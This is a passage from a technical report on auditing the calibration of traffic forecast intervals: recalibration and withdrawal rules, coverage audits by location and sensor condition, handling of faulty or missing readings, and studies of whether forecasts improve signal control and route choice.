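| A brief shock is under way or due, and errors from similar cases exist | Widen, using a margin from those cases | A 95% bound from at least 19 earlier match evenings |
| Errors have gradually grown or shrunk, with no consistent direction | Recalibrate on a rolling window | The start of winter |
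| Errors have leaned one way since a known date | Shift the interval now and retrain when enough new data exist | A toll or a new signal plan |
| Coverage is on target, but only because intervals have become very wide | Retrain, perhaps with new inputs | A new warehouse that has changed lorry traffic |
| No similar cases exist, or the interval includes outcomes that call for opposite actions | Withdraw the forecast from control | A closed bridge |

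A few misses are not enough to justify recalibration. If 90% intervals are well calibrated and mornings are independent, the probability of six or more misses in 20 mornings is about 1%. In a city with 2,000 sensors, about 20 would have that many misses by chance, so an operator should look for a cluster of such sensors or a known cause before recalibrating. Operators should watch interval width as closely as misses, because ACI can mask a failing model by making its intervals wider and wider. Yang and colleagues suggest treating very wide intervals as an alert that the model needs updating.

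The decision to withdraw forecasts can't depend on automatic detection alone. Chandra and colleagues' detector found 74% of the documented incidents in their tests, and 3.8% of its alerts were false. A control room that relied on it alone would have kept using forecasts through about a quarter of the incidents, so police reports and cameras should also be able to trigger a withdrawal. A faulty sensor is another reason to withdraw forecasts, and the signals need a fallback plan whenever forecasts are withdrawn. The model should keep forecasting in the background so that staff can score it under the new conditions before using it again.

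## Auditing coverage by location, regime and sensor condition

A developer who tunes a model and then reports its coverage has many chances to choose a flattering figure, and often does so without noticing. An audit by another department, a university or a consultant removes most of those chances, provided both sides agree on the rules before the first test forecast is made.

### Rules to fix before the test

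The auditor and the developer should settle five things in writing.

1. The intervals. The developer freezes the model, the calibration margins and any rule for updating them, such as ACI. The system stores each interval when it issues it, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. The groups. They should depend only on location, on the regime at issue time and on how long the sensor had been silent at issue time, because groups formed after the outcome can make a good forecast look bad.
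3. The target. An example is 90% coverage with at most 5% of outcomes on the harmful side of the interval.
4. The test period. It starts after the last calibration data and should include the seasons in which the agency will use the forecast.
5. The treatment of bad and missing readings.

Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, record every issued forecast in a ledger, including those whose outcome is never observed. Without a ledger, forecasts that nobody can score disappear from the results. For 207 sensors and 12 horizons, the ledger grows by about 715,000 entries a day, which an ordinary database can hold.

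An auditor who calculates coverage every week and stops as soon as it reaches 90% will pass too many bad forecasts. The auditor should either check once, at the end, or use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks.

Published leaderboards can't replace this audit. Wang and colleagues point out that the main leaderboards for time series foundation models separate results by field and sampling frequency, but not by regime.

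### What to report for each group

The invented audit below puts each forecast in one group. Speeds are in mph, and the target is 90%.

| Group at issue time | Issued | Scored | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady free flow | 20,000 | 19,600 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 10 | 14 |
| At risk of breakdown | 2,000 | 1,900 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 14 | 109 |
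| Lasting congestion | 3,000 | 2,850 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 12 | 21 |
| Sensor silent for over an hour | 2,000 | 240 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 24 | 44 |
| All | 27,000 | 24,590 | 92% | 5% | 3% | 11 | 22 |

The bottom row looks fine. But in the at-risk group, nearly one outcome in five was slower than the interval allowed.

The last column is the Winkler score used earlier to compare calibration methods, also called the interval score. For an interval from L to U, an outcome y and a permitted miss rate α, it is

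The interval score is (U − L) + (2/α) × (L − y) if the outcome y is below the interval, or (U − L) + (2/α) × (y − U) if it is above.

The interval score is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it misses. Lower is better, and for 90% intervals 2/α is 20. The at-risk group's score of 109 consists of 14 for width, 95 for outcomes below the interval, which missed by an average of 25 mph, and less than 1 for outcomes above it.

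Reporting the three parts separately shows an operator whether the forecast was too high or too low. The safest labels for the two penalties are "below" and "above", according to where the outcome fell relative to the interval. Other names can be confusing, since *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) uses "underprediction penalty" for outcomes below the interval, even though the forecast was too high in those cases.

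In the ten-day table near the start of the report, the intervals averaged 12 mph wide and one missed by 22 mph, so their average score is 12 + 20 × 22 / 10, or 56. Using 15 to 62 mph every day gives a width of 47 mph and one miss of 1 mph, for a score of 47 + 20 × 1 / 10, or 49. Lower scores are better, so the wide interval ranks first even though it gave the operator no information. If traffic had collapsed on one morning in 20 instead of one in ten, the narrow intervals would have averaged 34 and scored much better than the wide one. The ranking depends on how often breakdowns happen, which ten days of data can't establish, and the score doesn't account for the operator's threshold.

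*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends scores of this kind when exchangeability fails. These scores are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by giving the quantiles they believe. The paper calculates the score only for finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. An auditor of ACI needs both figures, because a method that returned infinite intervals for all the hard cases would get an excellent score on the rest.

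Interval scores are a fair way to compare two models on the same forecasts, but not to compare two places, because an erratic junction will have a worse score than a quiet one under any model.

### Ranking and mapping the locations

A citywide average can hide locations where coverage misses the target. *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series*, for example, averages the gap between actual and target coverage over all sensors and times, so with a 90% target, a sensor at 96% would offset one at 84%.

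Average coverage can hide much lower coverage in individual regions, as Yang and colleagues found for New York taxi demand. A method called UAT-GCN covered 89.1% of outcomes on average but 73.4% in the worst region. Prob-GNN's average of 93.9% looked too cautious if anything, yet it covered only 80.2% in its worst region.

Even if every region had the same true coverage, one would have the lowest measured coverage by chance. The worst-region figures are averages of monthly minimums, and each region supplies about 1,440 outcomes a month. If these outcomes were independent and every region had a true coverage of 89.1%, the lowest of 200 or so regions would typically be at about 87%. That is far above 73.4%, but hourly outcomes aren't independent, so chance could produce a lower minimum than 87%. The auditor can check whether the same regions come last every month, which would be unlikely if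 chance were the only cause.

A ranked list should show each location's coverage, its misses on the harmful side and the number of scored cases. A map shows whether the sensors with poor coverage are scattered over the city, which suggests separate local problems, or clustered. Ten in a row upstream of one on-ramp, for example, suggest a queue that the model fails to predict.

Zhou and Xiong (2026), in *Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations*, look for such clusters hour by hour. They check whether at least three connected sensors all had readings below their forecast intervals, or all had readings above them. Some outcomes are hidden at first, and the auditor retrieves them one at a time until the answer is certain. This could work for readings held in roadside cabinets, but not for readings that are permanently lost.

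In a test on METR-LA, 30% of outcomes were hidden in geographic clumps, affecting at most 63 sensors. Among audits not already settled, picking relevant sensors at random took 52 retrievals on average. A rule that favours sensors belonging to many nearly complete clusters took 42, so the auditor still had to fetch most of the missing data. A large gap in coverage can also hide an entire queue: in 39 of the 52 cases where a real cluster was initially hidden, no sensor in any such cluster was visible. When outcomes were hidden at random instead, there were only five cases with no such sensor visible.

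### How many cases an estimate needs

With n independent cases and a true coverage of c, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n).

Setting c to 0.9 and the margin to 0.02 gives n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 860. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces that many readings in three days, but readings so close together are not independent. It is safer to count each rush hour as one case.

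| Margin of error | Independent cases | Time at one rush hour per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 | 7 months |
| 3 points | 384 | 1.5 years |
| 2 points | 864 | 3.5 years |
| 1 point | 3,457 | 14 years |

Few models stay in service unchanged for 3.5 years. The cautious count may also be too strict, because a rush hour of 12 forecasts contains somewhat more information than a single forecast. If hits and misses within the hour have a correlation of r, the 12 are worth

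12 / (1 + 11r)

independent cases. With r at 0.5, that is 1.8. A year of 250 rush hours then supplies 3,000 forecasts worth about 460 cases, and the margin of error is 2.7 points. An auditor who treated all 3,000 as independent would report 1.1 points.

A block bootstrap avoids estimating r. The auditor draws whole days at random from the test period, with repeats, until the sample has as many days as the original, then calculates its coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the range. Keeping each day intact preserves the way misses cluster within it. Zhou and Xiong use 3,000 repetitions with 24-hour blocks for their traffic data.

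Errors also cluster by sensor. Sunesh, Ma and Nilol (2026), in *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data*, compared two ways of reconstructing missing speeds in Seattle. The better method's error was 0.087 mph lower than the other's. Resampling individual outages gave a 95% range of 0.008 to 0.170 mph for this improvement. Resampling whole detectors widened the range to 0.002 to 0.182 mph, which barely excludes zero.

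Detecting large failures takes much less data. Suppose an auditor raises an alarm at 16 or more misses in 100 independent rush hours, which takes about five months. Intervals that cover 90% of outcomes will trigger the alarm 4% of the time, and intervals that cover only 80% will trigger it 87% of the time. An audit this short still can't confirm that coverage is within 2 percentage points of 90%.

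### Pooling similar locations

If 20 similar sensors had independent misses, they would supply 860 cases in 43 mornings. But sensors share weather, holidays and crashes, so their misses are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between misses at different sensors on the same morning, the 20 sensors supply the equivalent of 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4, independent cases a morning. The audit then takes about 207 mornings, or ten months, compared with 3.5 years for one sensor. Choosing sensors on different corridors lowers the correlation and shortens the audit.

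Pooled coverage represents individual sensors well only if coverage is about the same at all of them. If 18 sensors have 92% coverage and two have 72%, pooled coverage is exactly 90%. The auditor should therefore publish each sensor's figure next to the pooled one, even though the individual figures are imprecise.

### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so serious that an agency hopes to see none during the test, such as a queue that blocks a fire station when its forecast probability was close to zero. If the failure has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no failures occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

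After 250 rush hours without a failure, the risk of failure in each rush hour could still be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper limit), or three failures a year. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 rush hours without a failure, or 12 years at one site. The upper limit is 3/n after n rush hours with no failures, and a single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 40 of the 250 rush hours were wet, the limit for wet rush hours is 7.5%. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In traffic, a queue that spills onto a street without a detector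 leaves no detector record, so the auditor should also search incident logs and camera footage.

### Checking hundreds of locations at once

Suppose a city has 400 sensors, each with 250 independent rush hours, and the forecast intervals for every sensor have exactly 90% coverage. A test that flags a sensor at 34 or more misses has a false alarm rate of 4%, so it will flag about 16 sensors by chance. The agency might then spend months repairing forecasts that work.

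The standard remedy is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Limiting the chance of any false flag in the city to 5% gives each test a rate of 5% / 400, or 0.0125%. This raises the threshold from 34 misses to 45, or 82% coverage. The 5% limit holds even if the sensors tend to miss on the same mornings. However, more real faults go undetected. The stricter test flags about four in five sensors whose true coverage is 80%, but only about one in nine of those at 85%.

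Splitting the test period is often better. The auditor uses the first half to pick, for example, the 20 worst sensors, then tests only those 20 on the second half. Each test can have a false alarm rate of 0.25%, 20 times the rate allowed when every sensor is tested. Since the second half wasn't used to choose the sensors, coverage at those that were just unlucky should return to about 90%. But each test has only half as many mornings.

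### Readings that are not measurements

We have assumed so far that the recorded outcomes are correct, but the sensor that records them may be faulty. Caltrans' *A Machine Learning Model for Generating Traffic Data on California Highway System* (2026) lists five kinds of anomaly in the state's detector data: flat lines, spikes, extreme lows, values stuck high and impossible combinations of readings.

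A sensor stuck at a plausible value inflates measured coverage. If it reports 62 mph all day, a model soon forecasts 62 and every interval contains the reading. Suppose this happens during a fifth of the test period and coverage is 87.5% the rest of the time. Measured coverage is then 0.8 × 87.5% + 20%, or 90%.

In *Measuring Traffic*, Bickel, Chen and colleagues (2007) warn that some detector faults cannot be spotted from a single reading, though they may be obvious from a comparison with neighbouring lanes. They describe how PeMS judged each detector on a whole day of data, counting zeros, very high occupancies and contradictory readings, and measuring how much the occupancy varied. A detector with a few bad readings in an otherwise normal day passed. Because each day's verdict came too late for live use, PeMS used the previous day's verdict, and an auditor who groups forecasts by sensor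 condition should use it too.

Treating zeros as real speeds causes the opposite error. In METR-LA and similar datasets, a zero usually marks a missing reading, and *GAS-PFN* (2026) excludes zeros from evaluation, as is standard. *TIMBA* (2024) reports that 8.10% of readings are missing in METR-LA and 0.02% in PEMS-BAY. If an evaluator counted METR-LA's zeros as real speeds, intervals that cover 90% of actual speeds would appear to cover only about 83%.

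Some zero readings are valid. A loop that reports no vehicles and no occupancy may be broken, or the road may be empty. A stationary queue also gives zero flow, but with occupancy near 100%. Deleting every zero would therefore remove data from the worst jams along with the faults. Zhou and Xiong treat zero speeds in METR-LA as missing but keep zero counts in their bus data.

The length of a run of zeros is useful evidence of a sensor's condition. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) flagged runs of zeros at 70 roadside devices that reported every ten minutes. Raising the minimum length beyond an hour hardly changed the flagged share, because most of the zeros belonged to long outages. In *Improve Traffic Volume Estimates from MnDOT's Regional Traffic Management Center*, Kwon (2020) describes a Minnesota system that calculates 13 daily measures for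 each detector and sorts detectors into four levels from healthy to nonfunctional. The measures include runs of zeros and runs of an identical non-zero count that last at least ten minutes. Kwon also found that roadworks and road hazards increased the runs of zeros. An auditor who automatically discards such runs may therefore be discarding data from roadworks, when traffic is hardest to forecast.

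The third problem is imputed values, which software fills in where readings are missing. PeMS filled gaps at one loop using linear relationships with the other loops at the same location. Such estimates vary less than real traffic, and a forecasting model may use the same neighbouring loops as inputs. Scoring an interval against an imputed value therefore partly compares one model with another, and usually makes coverage look too high. Caltrans is now developing a machine learning model to fill gaps across the state. This may help planners, but it will make it more important to mark every filled value.

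| Reading | Likely effect on measured coverage | Treatment in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at a plausible value | Too high | Compare with neighbouring lanes and mark as missing |
| Zero that means missing | Too low | Mark as missing if the run is long or the device log shows an outage |
| True zero | None if kept | Keep if occupancy, neighbours or cameras support it |
| Imputed value | Usually too high | Mark as missing |

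Rules for removing sensor readings must never depend on the forecast, because removing readings that fall far outside their forecast intervals would hide the forecast's misses. Public datasets also need checks for faulty or missing data. *RiskTraf* (2026) reports that most of the benchmarks it examined lacked speed and occupancy, replaced them with proxies or contained logically inconsistent records.

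### Outcomes that never arrive

Marking bad readings as missing leaves some forecasts without an outcome to check them against. This can bias an audit if outages aren't random, and Sunesh and colleagues found signs that they aren't. Using 147 Seattle detectors, they tried to predict which would be missing at the next five-minute step. Their model ranked a detector about to be missing above a working one 68.5% of the time with ordinary observed features, and 78.4% of the time with an estimate of the underlying state of traffic. The link need not be causal, since both outages and traffic may follow the time of day. Either way, coverage may differ between forecasts with recorded outcomes and those without.

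Huang and Chang measured how much this limits an audit. They grouped forecasts by the number of consecutive readings missing at issue time: none, 1 to 3, 4 to 12, or more than 12. On METR-LA, sensors in the last group had given no readings for over an hour. Their neural network used 12 past readings per sensor, so it had no recent data from these sensors. The table shows coverage for nominal 90% intervals, counting only real outcomes.

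| Data | Coverage, all scored forecasts | Coverage after long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA traffic speeds | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| AQI-36 air quality | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| AQI-437 air quality | 91.9% | 79.3% |

The air-quality stations report hourly, so a long gap there lasts more than 12 hours. The two air-quality datasets also overlap. These results show what an average can conceal, but they are not estimates for traffic.

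The small drop of 2.9 points on METR-LA reflects only 7.6% of the forecasts the network issued after long gaps (123,099 of 1,618,824). The rest had no real outcome to compare against, because a sensor that has reported nothing for an hour usually reports nothing for the next hour either.

To find what this leaves unknown, let v be the share of forecasts with an outcome and c the coverage among them. Coverage over all forecasts is

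v × c + (1 − v) × coverage among the unscored.

The last term can't be measured. If every unscored interval missed, it would be zero, and if every one hit, it would be 1 − v. Coverage over all forecasts must therefore lie between

v × c and v × c + (1 − v).

With v at 0.076 and c at 0.864, the range is 6.6% to 99.0%. Its width is always 1 − v, here 92.4 points, so unlike a margin of error, it does not shrink as the test runs longer and the network issues more forecasts. Narrowing it requires a larger share of real outcomes or an assumption about the missing ones.

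Missing data can leave coverage uncertain even in a well-maintained network. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a requirement that real-time traffic systems be designed to have speed and travel-time information available 90% of the time. If a tenth of the outcomes are missing and coverage among the rest is 90%, overall coverage could be anywhere from 81% to 91%.

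An agency can get more outcomes by hiding the inputs from working sensors, as if they had failed, and scoring the forecasts against the hidden readings. Hamad and colleagues did this for single-number forecasts and found that the models with the best accuracy on complete data often got worse fastest as sensors were removed. This test measures the effect of losing inputs, but not how forecasts perform in the conditions that make sensors fail, because the hidden sensors were working. To evaluate forecasts in those conditions, the agency needs an independent measurement, such as a temporary counter or position data from vehicles.

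### Why an inconclusive result is not a pass

Huang and Chang's audit can run continuously, and no one gains an advantage by choosing when to stop it. As outcomes arrive, it calculates bounds on the expected number of forecasts scored and the expected number covered. With a stated probability, all of these bounds hold throughout the test. The lower bound on coverage is the lowest expected number covered divided by the highest expected number scored. The upper bound is the highest expected number covered divided by the lowest expected number scored, capped at 100%. If the expected number covered is between 700 and 900 and the expected number scored is between 850 and 1,000, coverage is between 70% and 100%.

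There are four possible results:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Target supported | The lower bound is at or above the target |
| Undercoverage supported | The upper bound is below the target |
| Inconclusive | The target is between the bounds |
| Not estimable | No forecast in the group has a real outcome |

The 30 audits covered five datasets, three gap lengths and two nominal levels. Twenty-six were inconclusive and four had no scored cases. None supported a finding that coverage met the target or fell below it, even though measured coverage was only 57.5% after long gaps in one of the air-quality networks.

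The method is deliberately cautious. It treats all sensors and horizons at one moment as a single batch, because their forecasts may all miss together, and it makes no assumption about how one batch depends on the last. An auditor who assumed that separate days are independent could get narrower bounds and might have reached a verdict in some of these cases. The bounds also apply only to forecasts with outcomes, so even a "supported" result after long gaps on METR-LA would not have applied to the 92.4% of those forecasts that had no outcome.

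An inconclusive result means that the data are consistent with both adequate and inadequate coverage. If 18 of 20 independent rush hours fall inside their forecast intervals, measured coverage is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for true coverage runs from 68% to 99%. At 68%, nearly one forecast interval in three would miss the outcome. If an inconclusive result counted as a pass, the easiest way to avoid failing would be to run a short test or leave sensors unrepaired so that few outcomes are recorded.

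The agency can extend the test, pool similar sites or install a reference counter. Recalibrating on more data may improve future intervals, but, as Huang and Chang note, it adds no evidence about the intervals already issued. Until the test gives a result, the audit should list the group as unproven and exclude its coverage from any claim that the forecast has met its target. The level of proof required for each use belongs in the safety case.

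## Testing whether the forecast improves control

Testing whether a forecast improves control requires running the same controller with and without it and comparing the resulting traffic. Correct coverage is not enough to show a benefit. For example, the forecast's intervals may be right at junctions where the signals have no useful alternative timing, or the controller may do just as well by reacting to the queues it already measures.

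### How a controller uses a forecast

Forecast-based signal control usually uses model predictive control, which Li and Savla (2025) describe in *Adaptive model predictive control for traffic signal timing with unknown demand*. The controller measures the queues and predicts how they would change over the next few minutes under different signal plans. It adds up a penalty for each plan, usually based on queue length, and picks the plan with the lowest total. It then applies only the first step of that plan, measures the queues again and repeats the process.

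The main step in the calculation is to add the forecast arrivals to the current queue and subtract the vehicles the green can serve. If 20 vehicles are waiting, 8 more are forecast to arrive and the green can serve 15, the predicted next queue is 13.

The forecast used for control can be crude. *Information-Region MPC* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls a simulated network of 28 junctions by estimating the current arrival rates and assuming that they stay constant over the horizon. *Using Model Predictive Control To Reduce Traffic Emissions on Urban Freeways* (2025) plans four hours ahead on a simulated 10 km freeway using a simple statistical forecast, but it replans every 60 seconds, so new measurements keep correcting the forecast's errors. Frequent correction limits the damage from a bad forecast, but it also means that a better forecast helps only if it changes the signals sooner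 than the next measurements would have.

Some controllers use no forecast. The best known is max-pressure control, which gives green to the movements with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. Li and Savla propose a controller that looks one step ahead and needs no information about demand. It kept queues shorter than max-pressure control did in the early part of a simulation on a small grid. A forecast-based controller therefore has to beat good reactive controllers as well as fixed signal timings.

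### Planning for one future or several

A controller can plan for the expected demand or for a range of scenarios. In the invented example below, arrivals average 20 vehicles a minute, the same as in the normal scenario. The figures are delays in vehicle-minutes.

| Plan | Light, 10 a minute (30% chance) | Normal, 20 a minute (60%) | Heavy, 50 a minute (10%) | Average | Average of the worst 20% |
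|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 600 | 144 | 350 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 300 | 126 | 205 |
| C | 150 | 160 | 260 | 167 | 210 |

A controller that plans only for the expected 20 vehicles a minute picks plan A. One that averages over the scenarios picks plan B, because A does badly in heavy traffic. A robust controller picks plan C, whose worst case is the least bad.

A risk-averse controller falls between these. It may minimize the average of the worst outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Here, using the worst 20% again favours B. Alternatively, the controller may apply a chance constraint, accepting only plans that keep the probability of a bad event, such as spillback, below a limit. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint because it also accounts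 for how far the queue exceeds its limit.

A robust controller can use prediction intervals directly. *Connected Vehicle Data-driven Robust Optimization for Traffic Signal Timing* (2024) gives each movement at a junction a range of arrival rates and proves that the worst case is every rate at its upper bound. That makes the calculation easy but the plan very cautious. If four independent approaches each have a 5% chance of exceeding their bounds, all four will exceed them together about once in 160,000 cases. Wider intervals may also leave the plan unchanged, because a controller that divides green time in proportion to arrivals will give the same split if every upper bound rises by 30%.

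Enforcing risk limits takes more computing. In a simulation of traffic flow, *Risk Control of Traffic Flow Through Chance Constraints and Large Deviation Approximation* (2026) set a 0.5% limit on the chance of excessive local variation in speed. An approximate chance constraint took 3.7 seconds to solve and led to violations 0.61% of the time. A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) version reduced violations to 0.54% but took 268 seconds, far too long for signals that change every half minute.

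### The Xuancheng study

Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, tested the same set of forecasts for accuracy, calibration and effect on signal control. They used 29 days of traffic records from April 2023 in Xuancheng, China, and a part of the city's road network with nine signalized junctions and seven entry roads. They trained and tuned the forecasts on the first 17 days, calibrated the intervals on the next five and kept the last seven for testing.

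The forecasts gave the number of vehicles entering in each of the next 15 minutes. On the test days, their average error was 4.03% lower than that of a historical average for the same weekday and minute. A second model forecast each turning movement, and its error was 3.92% lower than that of the corresponding historical average. The 90% intervals that conformalized quantile regression produced for the entry roads covered 90.72% of outcomes.

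Coverage was only 75.66% when demand turned out to be high, but the researchers selected these cases by their outcome, and even calibrated intervals can fall short in a group selected that way. They also drew scenarios that preserved correlations in demand across roads and minutes. These gave better probabilities for network-wide surges than scenarios that treated each road and minute as independent, reducing the Brier score (the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0) by 3.6% to 8.8%.

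For the control test, the researchers simulated the hour from 7:00 to 8:00 on each test day. The controller could change the signals every 30 seconds and planned 60 seconds ahead. It minimized the total queue plus a penalty for roads more than 80% full. One version assumed no further arrivals, another used the forecast arrivals, and a third used the exact future arrivals. The researchers compared these with fixed timings and max-pressure. The queue figures below are averages over the hour, calculated from the published totals.

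| Controller | Vehicles in queues | Vehicles leaving the network | Road-time at least 80% full | Travel time of completed trips (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 297 | 2,968 | 13.63% | 247.0 |
| Max-pressure | 237 | 3,073 | 9.59% | 170.2 |
| Planner, no future arrivals | 236 | 3,103 | 10.37% | 182.4 |
| Planner, forecast arrivals | 251 | 3,028 | 10.33% | 171.8 |
| Planner, exact arrivals | 244 | 3,090 | 9.97% | 183.2 |

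Queues were 6.09% longer when the planner was given the forecast than when it was given no future arrivals. The 95% range for this effect runs from a 12.9% increase to a 1.2% decrease, so seven days of results can't establish that the forecast lengthened queues. Queues were shorter with the forecast on three of the seven days. Queues were also 3.39% longer on average when the planner was given exact arrivals, with a range from 7.2% longer to 3.1% shorter.

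Trips that finished within the hour took 10.6 seconds (6%) less with the forecast than without it. But this figure excludes vehicles still queued at 8:00, and about 75 fewer vehicles left the network with the forecast. The researchers had chosen total queue as the main measure in advance, which guards against choosing the measure with the best result afterward.

### Why the forecast did not help

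The researchers first found errors in the timing of information. An early version of the controller used a minute's complete vehicle count before that minute was over. The version with exact arrivals also counted some vehicles twice, once in the measured queue and once as future arrivals. Before the final test, the researchers corrected both errors by using the forecast from the previous minute and subtracting vehicles that had already arrived. Queues still didn't improve, so the timing errors weren't the only cause.

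The second was that seven of the nine junctions had only one signal phase that served any traffic in the simulated network. However good the forecast was, it could change decisions only at the other two, which had eight such phases each. Early versions were also limited because they used total demand on each entry road. With a forecast of 12 vehicles but no count of how many will turn left, a controller can't determine which phase they need. Forecasting each movement separately fixed this, though even exact movement totals did not improve a simpler controller's performance.

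The planner also modeled queues differently from the simulator. When two movements competed for the same green, the planner gave each a proportional share, while the simulator served vehicles in order of arrival. If eight left-turning vehicles wait ahead of eight going straight and the green can serve ten, the planner predicts that five of each will leave, but the simulator releases all eight left-turners and two others. The researchers found that the two models differed by 2.5 vehicles after a single step. The planner also evaluated each signal setting as if it would last the full 60 seconds, although the planner could change it after 30. More information may lead such a planner to make bolder decisions based on an inaccurate model of traffic. Long and colleagues call this plausible but didn't test it separately.

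Lastly, the planner optimized for two objectives. When it used exact arrivals, the time that roads spent at least 80% full fell by 3.78%, but total queues grew. An agency worried mainly about spillback might accept the longer queues, though the range for the 3.78% reduction also includes zero.

The result covers only one city, one month and seven test mornings. The researchers had to reconstruct some routes, and they had records of when vehicles set out, which only roughly indicate when they reached the edge of the network. The simulator tracks queues on whole roads and leaves out individual vehicles, lane changes and background traffic. The control test used only single-number forecasts. The researchers didn't go on to give the planner their intervals or scenarios, because exact arrivals had brought no benefit, so the study can't show whether calibrated uncertainty would have helped.

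### The perfect-information test

Before building a forecasting model, a developer can easily test the controller on recorded demand by giving it the exact future demand in place of a forecast. If this does not improve control, there is little reason to expect a gain from an imperfect forecast, and the developer should then examine the controller.

A planner with a wrong model can make a bad plan from correct information about the future, so a failed test doesn't show that the information is worthless. To check that their planner could use future arrivals, Long and colleagues built an artificial junction with two similar queues and a burst of traffic about to join the second. The planner gave green to the first queue when it lacked the future arrivals but switched to the second when it had them, which cut its own predicted cost by 61.5%. The planner could therefore use future arrivals when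 they clearly mattered, but on the real demand, either such moments were rare or other faults outweighed the benefit.

The test can be part of a longer series in which only the input to the controller changes.

| Input to the controller | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No future arrivals | The starting point |
| Current arrival rate held constant | The gain from expecting any arrivals |
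| Historical average for the time of day | The gain from knowing the daily pattern |
| Single-number forecast | The gain from the forecasting model |
| Calibrated scenarios | The gain from stating the uncertainty |
| Exact arrivals | The room left for better forecasts |

The Xuancheng study compared traffic control given no information about future arrivals, a single-number forecast, or the exact arrivals. It didn't test a version that used historical averages, so it can't show whether the 4% gain in accuracy had any effect of its own.

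Errors in the queue model need a separate test. *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) partly provides one by running its controllers with correct and with deliberately wrong model settings, each under both normal and noisy demand. However, the controllers with correct settings also receive the true demand, while those with wrong settings receive only estimates, so any loss could come from the model or from the demand forecast. Varying the model settings and the demand information independently would separate the two effects.

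Any such series also needs many more than seven days. If other days vary as much as the seven in Xuancheng did, it would take about 40 days to measure the forecast's effect on queues to within 3 percentage points.

### When better coverage makes routes worse

Unlike their signal study, Long and colleagues' routing study tested calibrated bounds in a decision. It used 150 pairs of origins and destinations in each of Beijing and Chengdu, with three possible routes per pair. For each trip, they chose the route with the lowest 90% upper bound on travel time. They then replayed the recorded speeds on 14 test days to see whether the trip would have met a fixed time limit.

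The raw bounds did not hold for all three routes at once often enough, so the researchers widened each route's bounds by a multiple of that route's spread. They chose the multiple using data from separate calibration days. Chengdu appears twice in the table because they tested two forecasting models there.

| Test | All three bounds hold | Change in late trips (percentage points) | Change in average travel time | Trips that changed route |
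|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 83.19% → 92.26% | +0.16 | +0.6 seconds | 2.9% |
| Chengdu, first model | 75.14% → 88.33% | +0.78 | +3.1 seconds | 19.1% |
| Chengdu, second model | 74.01% → 90.64% | +0.92 | +4.4 seconds | 16.6% |

Coverage improved in all three tests, but lateness got slightly worse. With the second Chengdu model, late trips rose from 17.47% to 18.39%. The 95% ranges for the change in lateness all exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases within these data. The increases are small, at most about nine extra late trips per 1,000.

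An invented example shows how this can happen. Route A is usually faster than route B, but its travel time varies more. Calibration shows that the gap between the typical time and the bound should be 75% larger on both routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time | 20 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Raw 90% bound | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Calibrated 90% bound | 27 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
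| Chance of taking over 24 minutes | 23% | 36% |

The rule picks A with the raw bounds and B with the calibrated ones, because the correction adds 3 minutes to A and only 1.5 to B. If the trip has to take no more than 24 minutes, B is late much more often than A, even when the calibrated bounds are exactly right and travel times follow a bell curve, as the last row assumes. If the limit were 27 minutes, B would be the better choice, at 7% late against 10% for A. The fault therefore lies in the rule rather than the calibration, because the rule compares 90% bounds when it should compare the chances of missing the actual limit.

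Two results support this explanation. When the researchers widened all the bounds by the same amount, no trip changed route and lateness stayed the same. The route changes that did occur were mostly in cases where the two best routes had similar raw bounds. In Chengdu with the second model, 60% of them fell in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between those bounds.

Other rules for choosing routes did better with the same forecasts. In Chengdu, choosing the route with the lowest average time made 16.81% of trips late, fewer than with either set of bounds. In a supplementary Beijing test, choosing the route least likely to exceed its time limit made 20.04% late, compared with 20.21% using raw bounds and 20.35% using calibrated ones. Even knowing the fastest route in advance would have left 12.83% late in Chengdu and 19.36% in Beijing, so forecasts could reduce late trips far more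 in Chengdu.

Calibrated bounds remain useful after a dispatcher chooses a route. If all three bounds hold together 90.64% of the time, the chosen route's bound holds at least that often, whatever rule the dispatcher used. The dispatcher could choose the route most likely to meet the limit and then tell the hospital that route's calibrated upper bound.

The study also includes a case where a better forecast did improve decisions. In Chengdu, the second model's speed errors were 14.91% smaller than a simpler model's. When both models used raw bounds, the second model reduced the share of late trips by 1.46 percentage points and saved an average of 7.5 seconds compared with the simpler one. The gain could also come from the second model's different estimates of spread.

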